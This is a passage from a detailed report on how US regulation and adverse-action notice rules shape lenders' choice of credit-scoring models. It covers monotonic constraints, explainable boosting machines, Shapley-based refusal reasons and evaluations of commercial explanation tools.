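| Banks it chiefly concerns | All that the Federal Reserve and OCC supervise; from 2017 also FDIC banks, mostly above $1 billion | Those above $30 billion in assets |
| Conceptual soundness | Design consistent with research and industry practice | Theory for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
| Validators | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | People with expertise and enough independence, wherever they sit in the bank |
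| Review of each model | At least yearly | As often as the model warrants |
| Documentation | Enough for an unfamiliar reader to understand the model | "Adequate" |

The revised test of conceptual soundness is the change that most affects which models banks choose. The agencies now accept that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical, and they name interpretability measures as one alternative. A bank that uses boosted trees can therefore rank how much each input contributes, where it once had to justify the design from research and practice. The change probably reflects what large banks and their examiners were already doing, since the agencies say they drew on 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. The agencies still treat complexity as a source of risk, so a simple model remains easier to defend, though by less than before.

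The agencies also stated that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they added that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Giving applicants inaccurate reasons violates the law, so an examiner who finds that a bank's explanation software names the wrong factors can still object, but would have to cite the notice rule.

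The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance still covers boosted trees and conventional neural networks. A language model that read loan applications would therefore be excluded, even though it would be harder to inspect than any boosted-tree model. The notice duty would still apply to it.

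The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded the agency's examiners' handbook and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The 1997 guidance had an appendix on safety and compliance issues specific to credit scoring. In the bulletin, the OCC also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

Five days later, on April 22, the CFPB issued the rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B. The rule also declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, which the test covered. CFPB's *Regulations and policy* lists the rule's other changes, which narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. These changes do not affect the duty to give reasons.

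In a separate rule of May 1, the CFPB cut back the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, dropping the reasons for denial among other items. Researchers might have used that data to learn whether lenders with complex models give different reasons from lenders with scorecards.

### The Comptroller's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed AI again on November 4, 2026, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for what others call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business.

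The OCC's new approach has six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Explainability falls under risk, as one of about nine factors a bank could weigh when it classifies a use of AI, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. The OCC suggests that banks may base the classification on the consequences of failure, how far the system acts on its own and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In 2011, the regulators treated complexity as a risk in itself. Under the new approach, a neural network that advises a loan officer could be classified as lower risk than a scorecard that automatically rejects applicants.

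The OCC says that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that they need not assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably study it anyway to prepare for examiners' questions. Morrison Foerster recommends it to clients as a guide to what examiners may consider. The framework does not change banks' legal obligations, and the OCC acknowledges in it that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

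### Criticism and the agencies' case

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr is a prominent critic of looser oversight. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that he warned a National Fair Housing Alliance symposium on AI that deregulation could set off a "race to the bottom" in financial services. He said weaker rules bring a "sugar high" and do harm later.

In November 2026 he said that rent and employment records used in credit decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The notice duty offers little protection against this. A refused applicant may learn that "rental history" was a principal reason and, if the record came from a consumer report, which company supplied it. But one letter can't show whether the factor hurts one group more than another. That requires comparing many applicants,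 which the effects test gave lenders a legal reason to do. An inspectable model would make it easier to act on the comparison, because the lender could see how much the suspect factor contributed and remove it.

The CFPB defends its changes mainly by arguing that circulars should not create obligations without the public comment a regulation requires. That is a reasonable complaint about the two-line endnote on post hoc explanations, which could have determined whether lenders used a whole class of models. The bank supervisors mainly argue that smaller banks need less elaborate controls, which is hard to dispute for a bank with a few simple models. The CFPB's claim that other regulators would cover the gap looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the federal bank supervisors have now relaxed their own guidance.

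### Which pressures remain

The notice duty is the firmest remaining pressure on lenders to use inspectable models. It is in the statute as well as in Regulation B, it binds banks and non-banks, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can act on it when federal agencies do not. But it requires only that a lender state its principal reasons accurately, and a lender can try to extract those reasons from a black-box model with software. Now that the 2022 circular is no longer in effect, no federal guidance says that lenders must first prove the software accurate.

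Supervision had affected the choice of model more, because validators examined the design itself, and it has also weakened more. A bank with $10 billion in assets now has little general guidance to follow if it wants to try boosted trees, and a bank with $100 billion can depart from the guidance it has without criticism. Both must still operate safely, and a bank that can't explain why its model approved a series of bad loans would have trouble showing that it had done so.

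These changes also offer a test of how much SR 11-7 held banks back. If the guidance was a major restraint, banks below $30 billion should now adopt complex credit models faster than before and start to catch up with the independent lenders that it never covered. If they keep using scorecards, cost, habit or small gains in accuracy are more likely to explain why they avoided complex models. The test is imperfect because AI tools are also improving and getting cheaper, which would raise adoption among all lenders. Banks may also hesitate to rebuild their models around guidance that a later administration could reverse.

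## Machine-learning credit models designed to produce reasons

A lender that wants both a complex model and a truthful refusal letter can restrict the model during training so that the reasons for its scores make sense. Equifax (a large US credit bureau) and FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac) both built models this way. Explanation software alone could not solve their problem, because a score from an unrestricted model can be low for an absurd reason even when the software reports that reason correctly.

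### Refused for owing too little

FICO's 2018 white paper *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers* describes a test in which the company trained unrestricted boosted trees on the data behind its FICO Score 9. When FICO simulated people paying down their cards, 9.2 per cent of records got a lower score, although most people expect paying off card debt to raise a score, or at least not lower it. The model counted a low balance against those people, so an accurate refusal letter might have had to, in effect, list owing too little as a reason.

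Equifax found a similar fault in a neural network for subprime car loans. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021) increased the amount past due in a person's file, held the other factors fixed, and found that the score rose. They attribute this to training on factors that carry much the same information, which can give one factor too much weight and offset it with a weight of the wrong sign on another. They attribute another odd curve, which rose and then fell, to noise in the training sample.

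The refusal letter would hide the fault because it names a factor without saying whether the applicant's value was too high or too low. Someone who reads "amount past due" will assume that they owe too much, but if they pay, this network lowers their score. The notice rule does not forbid such a reason. As Shanklin and colleagues interpret it, the rule requires reasons to be faithful to the scoring model, and this one is. Naming factors alone helps applicants only if the model treats each factor the way they would guess. McBurnett and colleagues conclude that a model can be explained because of how it is built.

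### Monotonic constraints in boosted trees

A monotonic constraint lets an increase in an input move the score in only one direction. If predicted risk must never fall as past-due debt rises, then of two applicants who differ only in that debt, the one who owes more must get an equal or higher predicted risk. *Monotonic Constraints*, a manual page for the popular boosted-tree program XGBoost, describes how to impose this with one setting, a list that has 1 for each input whose increase can only raise the prediction, −1 for each whose increase can only lower it, and 0 for the rest.

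The program enforces the rule while it grows each tree. For example, it might test splitting people by whether their past-due debt exceeds $500. It calculates the best prediction for each group. If the group that owes less would get the higher risk, the program rejects the split, however much it would have reduced the error, and tries another. Sometimes the rule eliminates every candidate split, and the branch stops growing.

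Checking each question separately isn't enough, because a later question about another input could raise the predicted risk of some people on the low-debt side above that of people on the high-debt side. The program therefore also sets a maximum prediction for the low-debt branch and a minimum for the high-debt branch. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, show that these limits can be stricter than necessary. In their example, the first split gives predictions of 0.3 and 0.6. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, then set the limit for both branches at the midpoint, 0.45. One group in the lower branch had a true value of 0.7 but got a prediction of 0.45, although 0.7 would not have broken the rule. A slower method that tracked which leaves conflicted predicted 0.7 for that group.

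Once every tree obeys the rule, the whole model does too, since a sum of functions that never fall never falls either.

A person still has to choose the direction of each monotonicity constraint. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, based these choices on economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left an input unconstrained where the evidence was mixed. In his tests, the constraints barely reduced predictive performance on large datasets but reduced it more on small ones.

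### Monotonic constraints in neural networks

An input to a neural network affects the score along many paths, and its effect along each one depends on the product of the weights on that path. FICO's *Trusted AI* describes how the company controls the signs of these products by giving every node a polarity of plus one, minus one or zero. A connection between nodes of the same nonzero polarity must have a positive weight, and a connection between nodes of opposite polarity must have a negative one. A node with polarity zero, which suits an input with no required direction, can have weights of either sign. In FICO's example, the share of a balance that a customer has paid feeds a hidden node with weight −2.2, and that node feeds the score with weight −1.7. The product is +3.74, so paying more raises the score along that path. Training adjusts the weights and re-estimates the hidden nodes' polarities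 after each round.

Equifax at first corrected its neural networks after training them. *Optimizing Neural Networks For Risk Assessment* (Turner and McBurnett, 2020), a patent application in a family dating from 2015, describes measuring how the score changes with each input. If the score moves in the wrong direction, the builder removes the input or changes the number of nodes or layers, and repeats this until the score moves in the right direction for every input.

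A later Equifax patent, *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks* (Turner, Jordan and Joshua, 2020), made the rule part of training. It requires the product of the weights along every path to be positive, and adds a penalty to the training error when any product is not. The software increases the penalty if the network still breaks the rule and reduces it if the predictions become too poor. This is stricter than monotonicity requires, because a network with a slightly negative path can still be monotonic if positive paths always outweigh it.

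### What monotonicity does and does not guarantee

When every factor is constrained, the best value of each one lies at the same end of its range for every applicant. The lender can then measure how far an applicant falls short of the best value on each factor, and no shortfall is negative. Lenders call this method points below maximum. An applicant who improves a named factor while everything else stays the same will not lose points. However, a small improvement may not change the score in a boosted-tree model, because its predictions move in steps, so McBurnett and colleagues' claim that the score "will always improve" is too strong for these models.

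Borrowers also can't always change one factor at a time. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a credit agency's messages that praised a customer for using little credit and warned the same customer about having fewer than five accounts. Each message could be right about its own factor and still leave the customer unsure whether to open another account.

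The constraints also do not settle how to divide a penalty that two factors cause together. The earlier model, which deducts 30 points only when an applicant has both a recent late payment and a nearly full card, is monotonic because each factor can only lower the score. One method in Turner and McBurnett's application starts from a perfect file and replaces each value separately with the applicant's own. Neither the late payment nor the full card lowers the score alone, so both factors get zero and the 30 points disappear from the reasons. Starting from the applicant's file and correcting each factor separately would instead count the 30 points twice, since either correction restores all of them.

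A constrained model still differs from a scorecard because the same band of a variable can be worth different amounts to different people, as Equifax's *Explainable AI in practice* (2020) illustrates. The constraint ensures only that those amounts move in a consistent direction. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024), slides about a trial in Spain's regulatory sandbox, nevertheless calls such models "fully explainable and interpretable". *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a review with a co-author at the card company Discover, counts monotonic boosted trees as interpretable but says that only advanced technical practitioners can understand their results.

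### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine restricts how inputs combine. It learns one curve per input, plus a few terms for pairs, and adds them up. If p is now the probability of default, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one input and each fⱼₖ is a surface for two. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe the training. The program fits a very small tree to one input, updates the errors, moves to the next input, and goes round all of them up to ten thousand times. Each step is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. The program then adds together all the trees for one input, which gives a curve that a person can plot.

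The lender finds the reasons by looking up two people on each curve, the applicant and a reference applicant, and taking the difference. Here is an invented case, in which higher numbers mean more risk:

| Term | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Length of history | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Inquiries | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Length of history with inquiries | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
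| Total | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

A gap of 2.2 means that the applicant's odds of default are about nine times the reference applicant's. Utilisation is clearly the first reason, but the second depends on how the lender assigns the pair term. If it splits the 0.2 equally, length of history leads inquiries by 0.6 to 0.5. If it assigns all of it to inquiries, they lead by 0.6 to 0.5 instead. Because the pair term is separate in the model, a validator can at least see how much of the score could be assigned either way. A lender that leaves pair terms out avoids this ambiguity and has a scorecard with smoother steps.

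An additive model can still learn an effect in the wrong direction, as the pneumonia model did when it treated asthma as protective. A builder who sees such an error in the model's curves can correct it. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) instead uses monotonic constraints to prevent these errors in additive neural networks. Explainable boosting machines have spread beyond lending, and Amsterdam chose one for a welfare model.

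### Penalised logistic tree regression

Penalised logistic tree regression keeps the lender's familiar regression and uses small trees only to prepare its inputs. Schwartz and colleagues describe a program that first grows trees with one or two questions and turns their answers into yes-or-no flags. One flag might mark applicants whose last late payment was less than 12 months ago, and another those who also use more than 80 per cent of their credit. The program then fits a logistic regression to the original inputs and all the flags, with a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. The penalty is needed because the number of flags grows quickly with the number of inputs, and ten inputs already make 45 pairs.

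A refused applicant loses a fixed amount for each flag that applies. If a flag combines two conditions, the lender can write a reason code that names both, such as "recent late payment with high utilisation". The combined code describes the model more accurately than two separate codes would, but someone has to write a phrase for every pair that remains in the regression.

Schwartz and colleagues tested this method and explainable boosting machines on loans from the online lender Lending Club. They first trained an unrestricted boosted-tree model on all the inputs, then used SHAP to rank the inputs and kept the top ten, reducing their number by 88.5 per cent. The readable models trained on those ten inputs performed about as well as the unrestricted model. SHAP, a post hoc method, is used here only to choose the inputs and not to produce the reasons an applicant receives, so its approximations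 can't make the reasons in a letter false.

Some newer work applies scorecard ideas to black-box models. Scorecard builders use a measure called weight of evidence to compare good and bad borrowers within each range of a factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) adapts this measure and relates it to the reasons in adverse action notices.

### The 2018 FICO challenge

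In 2018 FICO invited researchers to predict defaults on home equity credit lines and explain the predictions. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised records with 23 inputs, and asked that, for several inputs, predicted risk only rise or only fall as the input increased. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, entrants were supposed to build a complicated black box and explain it. Cynthia Rudin's group instead submitted a model that people could read.

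The group's entry, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), sorts the 23 inputs into ten themes, such as delinquency. Each theme is a small scorecard with its own estimate of default risk, and the model combines the ten estimates into one. A scorecard adds up points for each condition a person meets. For an outside risk score, a person gets 0.782 for being below 64, another 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81, and everyone with a score on file gets −1.094. Someone with a score of 33 meets every condition and gets a total of 1.799, while someone at 73 gets 0.269. The group allowed no negative weight on any of the four thresholds, so a lower score can never reduce the predicted risk.

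The group chose reasons by taking the two themes that added most to an applicant's risk and the two largest steps within each. One applicant with a predicted 95.2 per cent risk of default got two reasons about delinquency and two about the age of the accounts. The two age reasons were the same measurement at different thresholds, 48 and 69 months, so a refusal letter would have named only three factors. The procedure can also omit a factor from the third-largest theme even if that factor added more to the applicant's risk than one on the list. A lender would have to fix this, because the notice rule forbids leaving out a principal reason.

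The model was as accurate as the other common machine-learning methods the group tried, averaged over five random splits of the data. It won the FICO Recognition Award. The group had expected most methods to perform about equally because each of the 23 inputs already had a clear meaning and the algorithm didn't have to discover useful combinations. A lender with thousands of raw transaction records might get a different result.

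The group also doubted that companies would want its model. It conceded that a fully readable model is "not usually desirable from a business perspective", because a firm that sells scores may prefer to keep its formula secret. Requiring firms to give each applicant reasons does little to change that preference.

### Why Equifax, FICO and BBVA say they did it

Equifax's patents are the best evidence that the notice duty affected a model's design. Turner and McBurnett write that the usual way of assigning adverse action codes, developed for logistic regression, may not work for machine learning, because an input's effect can change direction. They solve this by changing the network. The patent claims cover producing explanation codes and sending them with the score, so giving reasons was part of the invention. The first filing was in March 2015, seven years before the CFPB warned lenders about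 complex algorithms, so the older duty to give reasons is the more likely cause.

Turner later said in an Equifax magazine that black-box machine learning had been "not usable in the highly regulated credit-risk industry" until the firm's recent work. Equifax also says it met many times with the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the CFPB and other agencies about its explainable models. It introduced NeuroDecision, its constrained neural network, to customers in March 2018, according to the press release announcing the patent (Equifax, 2018).

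Equifax could have left its networks unconstrained and used a simple regression to explain them. McBurnett and colleagues tested how well a regression could stand in for a NeuroDecision model with the same 30 inputs. The two models' reason codes differed in content or order for 95 per cent of consumers. Equifax therefore requires the reasons to come from the model that computes the score, a stricter rule than Regulation B states. One limit of the test is that McBurnett and colleagues work for Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision.

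Their paper also weakens the case that the mandate was the only cause. They report that constrained networks predicted better than unconstrained ones on later data in every comparison they made, because the unconstrained networks fitted noise. If so, Equifax would have had a commercial reason to use constraints even without refusal letters.

FICO instead trains a machine-learning model in the laboratory, then approximates it with scorecards that its experts constrain. The machine-learning model took about 40 hours of staff time to build, compared with roughly 800 for the scorecards behind a FICO Score. FICO says the conversion allows it to adhere to "legal and operational constraints", and elsewhere describes opacity as a particular problem in consumer lending because regulations require adverse action notices. These statements are less persuasive than Equifax's patents because FICO had good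 commercial reasons to argue that regulated lenders need scorecards. It already sold them, and it complained in its white paper that machine learning lowers the barriers for new competitors.

*Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (Unceta, 2018), a paper from the Spanish bank BBVA, proposes training an interpretable model to copy the decisions of a high-performing one to satisfy compliance requirements. Unceta objects to explaining individual predictions because the explanations rest on transformed inputs that people can't interpret. The copy's reasons are the real ones only if the bank uses the copy to make decisions; if it keeps using the original model, it has the same mismatch that Equifax measured.

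Some builders believe the law requires monotonicity. Chen and colleagues call monotonic constraints essential to the legal requirements for lending models, and say that a model described by Wells Fargo could not be used in practice partly because it seemed to lack them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) refers to "regulatory and business requirements" for monotonic relationships, which it enforces by fixing the sign of each coefficient in a scorecard. Regulation B contains no such general rule, and the closest it comes is a ban on giving older applicants fewer points for their age. Builders may have inferred a broader requirement from what validators questioned and from what they themselves were willing to tell a customer. If so, the explanation requirement influenced their models through an industry convention stricter than the law.

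## Computing reasons after the fact for black-box credit models

Equifax and FICO changed their models so that the reasons for a refusal would make sense. A lender can instead keep its model unchanged and use a separate method to calculate the reasons each time it refuses someone. The notice rule allows for this because the lender only needs a ranked list of factors for its letter.

*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) suggests using Shapley values to explain refusals to applicants, and calls them the clearest method available. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, set out a step-by-step procedure for doing this. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

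### Dividing the gap between two scores

The bank first groups the model's inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, so that several measures of late payment become one factor. It then picks a reference applicant whom it would have approved and calculates the gap between the two applicants' log-odds of default. Shapley values divide that gap among the factors, and the bank names the factors with the largest shares.

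Dividing the deduction among factors is easy for an additive model and takes more work when factors interact. For the model that deducts 30 points only when an applicant has both a recent late payment and a nearly full card, the bank starts with a reference applicant who has neither and switches in the refused applicant's values one at a time. If the late payment goes in first, the score doesn't change, and the nearly full card then lowers it by 30 points. In the opposite order, the late payment lowers it by 30. Each factor's deduction averages 15 points over the two orders, and these shares add up to the actual deduction.

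Write f for the log-odds of default, a₁ and a₂ for the applicant's values, and r₁ and r₂ for the reference applicant's. With two factors,

share of factor 1 = ½ [f(a₁, a₂) − f(r₁, a₂)] + ½ [f(a₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of factor 1 when factor 2 has the applicant's value, and the second is its effect when factor 2 has the reference applicant's value. With K factors, the share of factor k is

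Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [f(S and k) − f(S)]

S runs over every set of factors that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. f(S) is the score of a mixed file that takes the factors in S from the applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before k.

With K factors, the bank has to score all 2^K possible mixtures of the two files. That is 1,024 scores for ten factors and about a million for 20, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. A model with hundreds of separate inputs has too many mixtures to score, so the bank must either group the inputs or use software that approximates the answer.

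Grouping closely related inputs also avoids unrealistic combinations. If the bank switches them separately, it may score a file with four late accounts and nothing past due. The training data contained no such file, so the model's score for it means little.

Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on a neural network with ten inputs, using simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. The bank in their example refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 25 per cent. The reference applicant, built from the 75th percentile of each input, has a risk of 1.6 per cent. The table shows how the procedure divided the gap for two refused applicants.

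| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Inquiries | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Late payments | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Utilisation | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The first applicant's letter would name the age of the credit history and the number of inquiries. The second applicant's letter would name late payments and then the credit history. Without grouping, three of the second applicant's four largest shares would have concerned late payments, so one problem would have taken up most of the letter. Grouping also raised the credit history's share from 26.5 to 30.2 per cent, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. So the bank's choice of groups affects the ranking of reasons as well as their wording.

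### Faults that count only together

Dividing a joint penalty equally between factors can leave the most useful reasons out of the letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley calculation gives history and utilisation 2 each, so a letter with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter would. If the utilisation figure were a credit bureau's mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

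Two common tests of faithfulness give conflicting results for this letter. One replaces the named factors with the reference applicant's values and measures how far the log-odds fall. The other keeps only the named factors at the applicant's values and measures how much of the gap remains. The results for this example are below.

| Factors named | Fall when both are corrected | Gap left when only these are bad |
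|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| History and delinquency | 7 | 3 |

The pair of reasons in the Shapley letter is the best possible on the second test, but the pair of history and delinquency does better on the first. A lender could cite whichever test favoured its method.

Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model imposes a single penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight. The Shapley calculation would at least attribute half the penalty to each.

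The usual letter has room for four reasons and would list all four factors in the example. Most models score more factors than that, so the lender must choose which to list. Regulation B does not say how to rank factors that jointly lower an applicant's score.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Every share also depends on which file the bank uses for comparison. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a file with the best or nearly the best values, and suggest that medians might be more reasonable. A comparison with the closest file that the bank would approve would help the applicant most, since it shows the smallest change that would be enough for approval. But this file differs for each applicant, which makes the method harder to explain to customers, and the bank has only an estimate of where the approval boundary lies. The bank could also restrict the search to factors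 that applicants can readily change.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant near the approval boundary, because the letter has to explain why the bank refused the application rather than approved it. If the reference applicant is near-perfect, the letter can list shortcomings that many approved borrowers share. The Wells Fargo example has this weakness, because its reference applicant has a risk of 1.6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent limit.

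Even a rule requiring comparison with people who barely passed would leave a lot of choice about which of those people to use. Agus Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Denis Burakov tested this in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They simulated credit files, trained boosted trees on them and set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20 per cent. In each of five runs they explained 400 refusals twice, using 50 reference applicants each time. The first 50 were chosen at random from people just inside the approval boundary. The second 50 were the people in that same band who most often landed in the same final branches of the trees as the refused applicant.

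The leading reason for refusal changed for 32 per cent of refused applicants, although their files and the model stayed the same. One of these applicants had an account at least 90 days late and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 credit limit. The shares below are in log-odds.

| | Random sample of near-passers | Most similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation in reference group | 53% | 27% |
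| Share of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share of file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

People in the random sample used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so utilisation could not explain the gap. The similar people all had late payments, as the applicant did, so delinquency explained less of the gap and revolving credit became the top reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large.

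The random sample also makes file age the second reason, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation was designed so that people with high utilisation were less risky if their credit history was short, so a long history counted against the applicant. The calculation was correct, but few readers of the letter would guess that their history was too long. Comparing this applicant with the most similar near-passers removes the reason, but the model still counts a long history against people with high utilisation. A lender would have to change the model to stop that, for example by constraining the effect of file age.

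The official commentary describes comparing an applicant with average applicants at or just above the pass mark, and using the random sample is closer to that than using the most similar people. Other methods must produce substantially similar results. If real files behave like the simulated ones, a lender that compares applicants with the most similar people might struggle to meet that condition, because about one letter in three would begin with a different reason.

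### How the commercial tools performed

Most lenders would buy software to compute these reasons, and the vendors make many of these choices for them. Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab to test such software in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). JPMorgan Chase helped fund the work.

A credit bureau supplied records covering 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. Blattner and Spiess selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, which gave them more than 600,000 records with 652 inputs. The models predicted whether a borrower would go bankrupt, fall seriously behind on a card or have a card debt written off within two years.

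Two simpler models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 of the 652 inputs, while two complex ones, boosted trees and a larger neural network, used all of them. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Four companies also supplied models of their own, including boosted trees with monotonic constraints.

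Seven companies took part in the wider study: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four versions of open-source tools, for a total of nine tools. Each tool had to identify four inputs for each of 3,000 applicants whose risk of default was above 10 per cent according to the boosted trees.

Four of the nine tools used SHAP and named the inputs that raised the predicted risk most. Two others used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could name an input that had helped the applicant. The remaining three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one applicant. Nair and colleagues had rejected LIME for refusal letters because the reference applicant can be far from the refused applicant, where the linear model may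 no longer fit.

Blattner and Spiess had no list of true reasons to check the tools' answers against, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four inputs a tool had named. If the model approved many of them, something else must have caused the refusal. In the second, they improved the four inputs and recorded how many refused applicants the model would then approve. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs, and counted how many of the four inputs each pair of tools had in common.

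| Test | Tools | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants approved (lower is better) | SHAP, risk-raising inputs | 9% | 4% |
| | LIME | 18% | 28% |
| | Random inputs | 27% | 33% |
| Approved after improving four inputs (higher is better) | SHAP, risk-raising inputs | 9% | 13% |
| | LIME | 16% | 3% |
| | Random inputs | 2% | 2% |
| Inputs two tools share, out of four | SHAP, risk-raising inputs | 2.4 | 1.8 |
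| | LIME | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The four SHAP tools that looked only for risk-raising inputs performed well on complex models. LIME did reasonably well on the logistic regression, perhaps because a linear approximation suits it, but was barely better than chance on complex models. Improving the inputs it named raised the predicted risk slightly on average. A poor tool could therefore be adequate for a lender with a scorecard-like model, but not for one with boosted trees.

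The better tools succeeded on the first test, but in the second the model still refused 87 per cent of applicants after the improvements. The results probably differ because credit inputs move together. Someone who matches an applicant on four measures of late payment will usually resemble that applicant on dozens of related ones, and the model will refuse them both. Improving only those four inputs leaves the related ones unchanged. Some applicants also started far above the 10 per cent limit.

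Even the good tools agreed poorly. On average, they shared fewer than two of four inputs on complex models, and only 2.4 on the logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. Different settings may explain part of this, since one company considered only continuous inputs with a consistent direction. Blattner and Spiess conclude that most of the disagreement on complex models disappears once related inputs count as the same reason, but their figures only partly support this. Grouping inputs by the kind of information they carry, such as balances or inquiries, raised agreement from 1.8 to 2.3. Grouping by loan product raised it to 3.1, but with just four product categories, some agreement is almost inevitable.

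The companies were also asked to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, which the law does not require. On average, the tools proposed eight changes for the logistic regression, which worked for 80 per cent of applicants, and 62 for the boosted trees, which worked for 36 per cent. One tool succeeded with 98 per cent of applicants on the boosted trees, but it needed about 235 changes for each. For roughly a third of applicants, a tool's reasons for refusal and its advice shared no inputs. A lender that treats the reasons in its letters as advice would mislead many of these applicants.

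The study does not show that these tools meet the law's strictest requirement, which is to give applicants the principal reasons for a decision. The bureau hid the names of some inputs, so nobody could turn the results into the reason codes that applicants would read. A tool can also beat random guessing without finding the principal reasons. A lender could use these tests to rule out a bad tool, but it would need more evidence to prove that its letters were accurate.

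### Who chooses the explanation

When several explanations are defensible, the lender decides which one the applicant sees. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, a 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues, for the objection that providers can use this freedom to choose explanations that are hard to contest. A lender that did not want to disclose one factor could try different reference groups until another factor ranked first. The letter would still report a correct calculation, and an applicant who received only that letter could not tell that the lender had tried others.

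When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the reference applicants fixed and rebuilt the model with two other boosted-tree programs, the leading reason stayed the same for 94 to 97 per cent of applicants. Most of the lender's freedom in their simulation therefore came from the choice of reference group. A regulator could fix that group, or at least require the lender to fix it in advance. Their model had only six factors, however. In Blattner and Spiess's data, the inputs that the good SHAP tools identified for the boosted trees and for the large neural network overlapped by only 30 per cent. Some of that difference is legitimate, because two models can reject the same person for different reasons.

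Shanklin and colleagues want lenders and auditors to state which comparisons they used and justify them by the purpose of the notice. That would help bank examiners more than applicants, but examiners now have less general guidance to enforce. The objection also applies to scorecards, because the lender still chooses the reference applicant. But an outsider with the scorecard can work out every alternative list of reasons by hand and quickly see whether the lender picked a convenient one.

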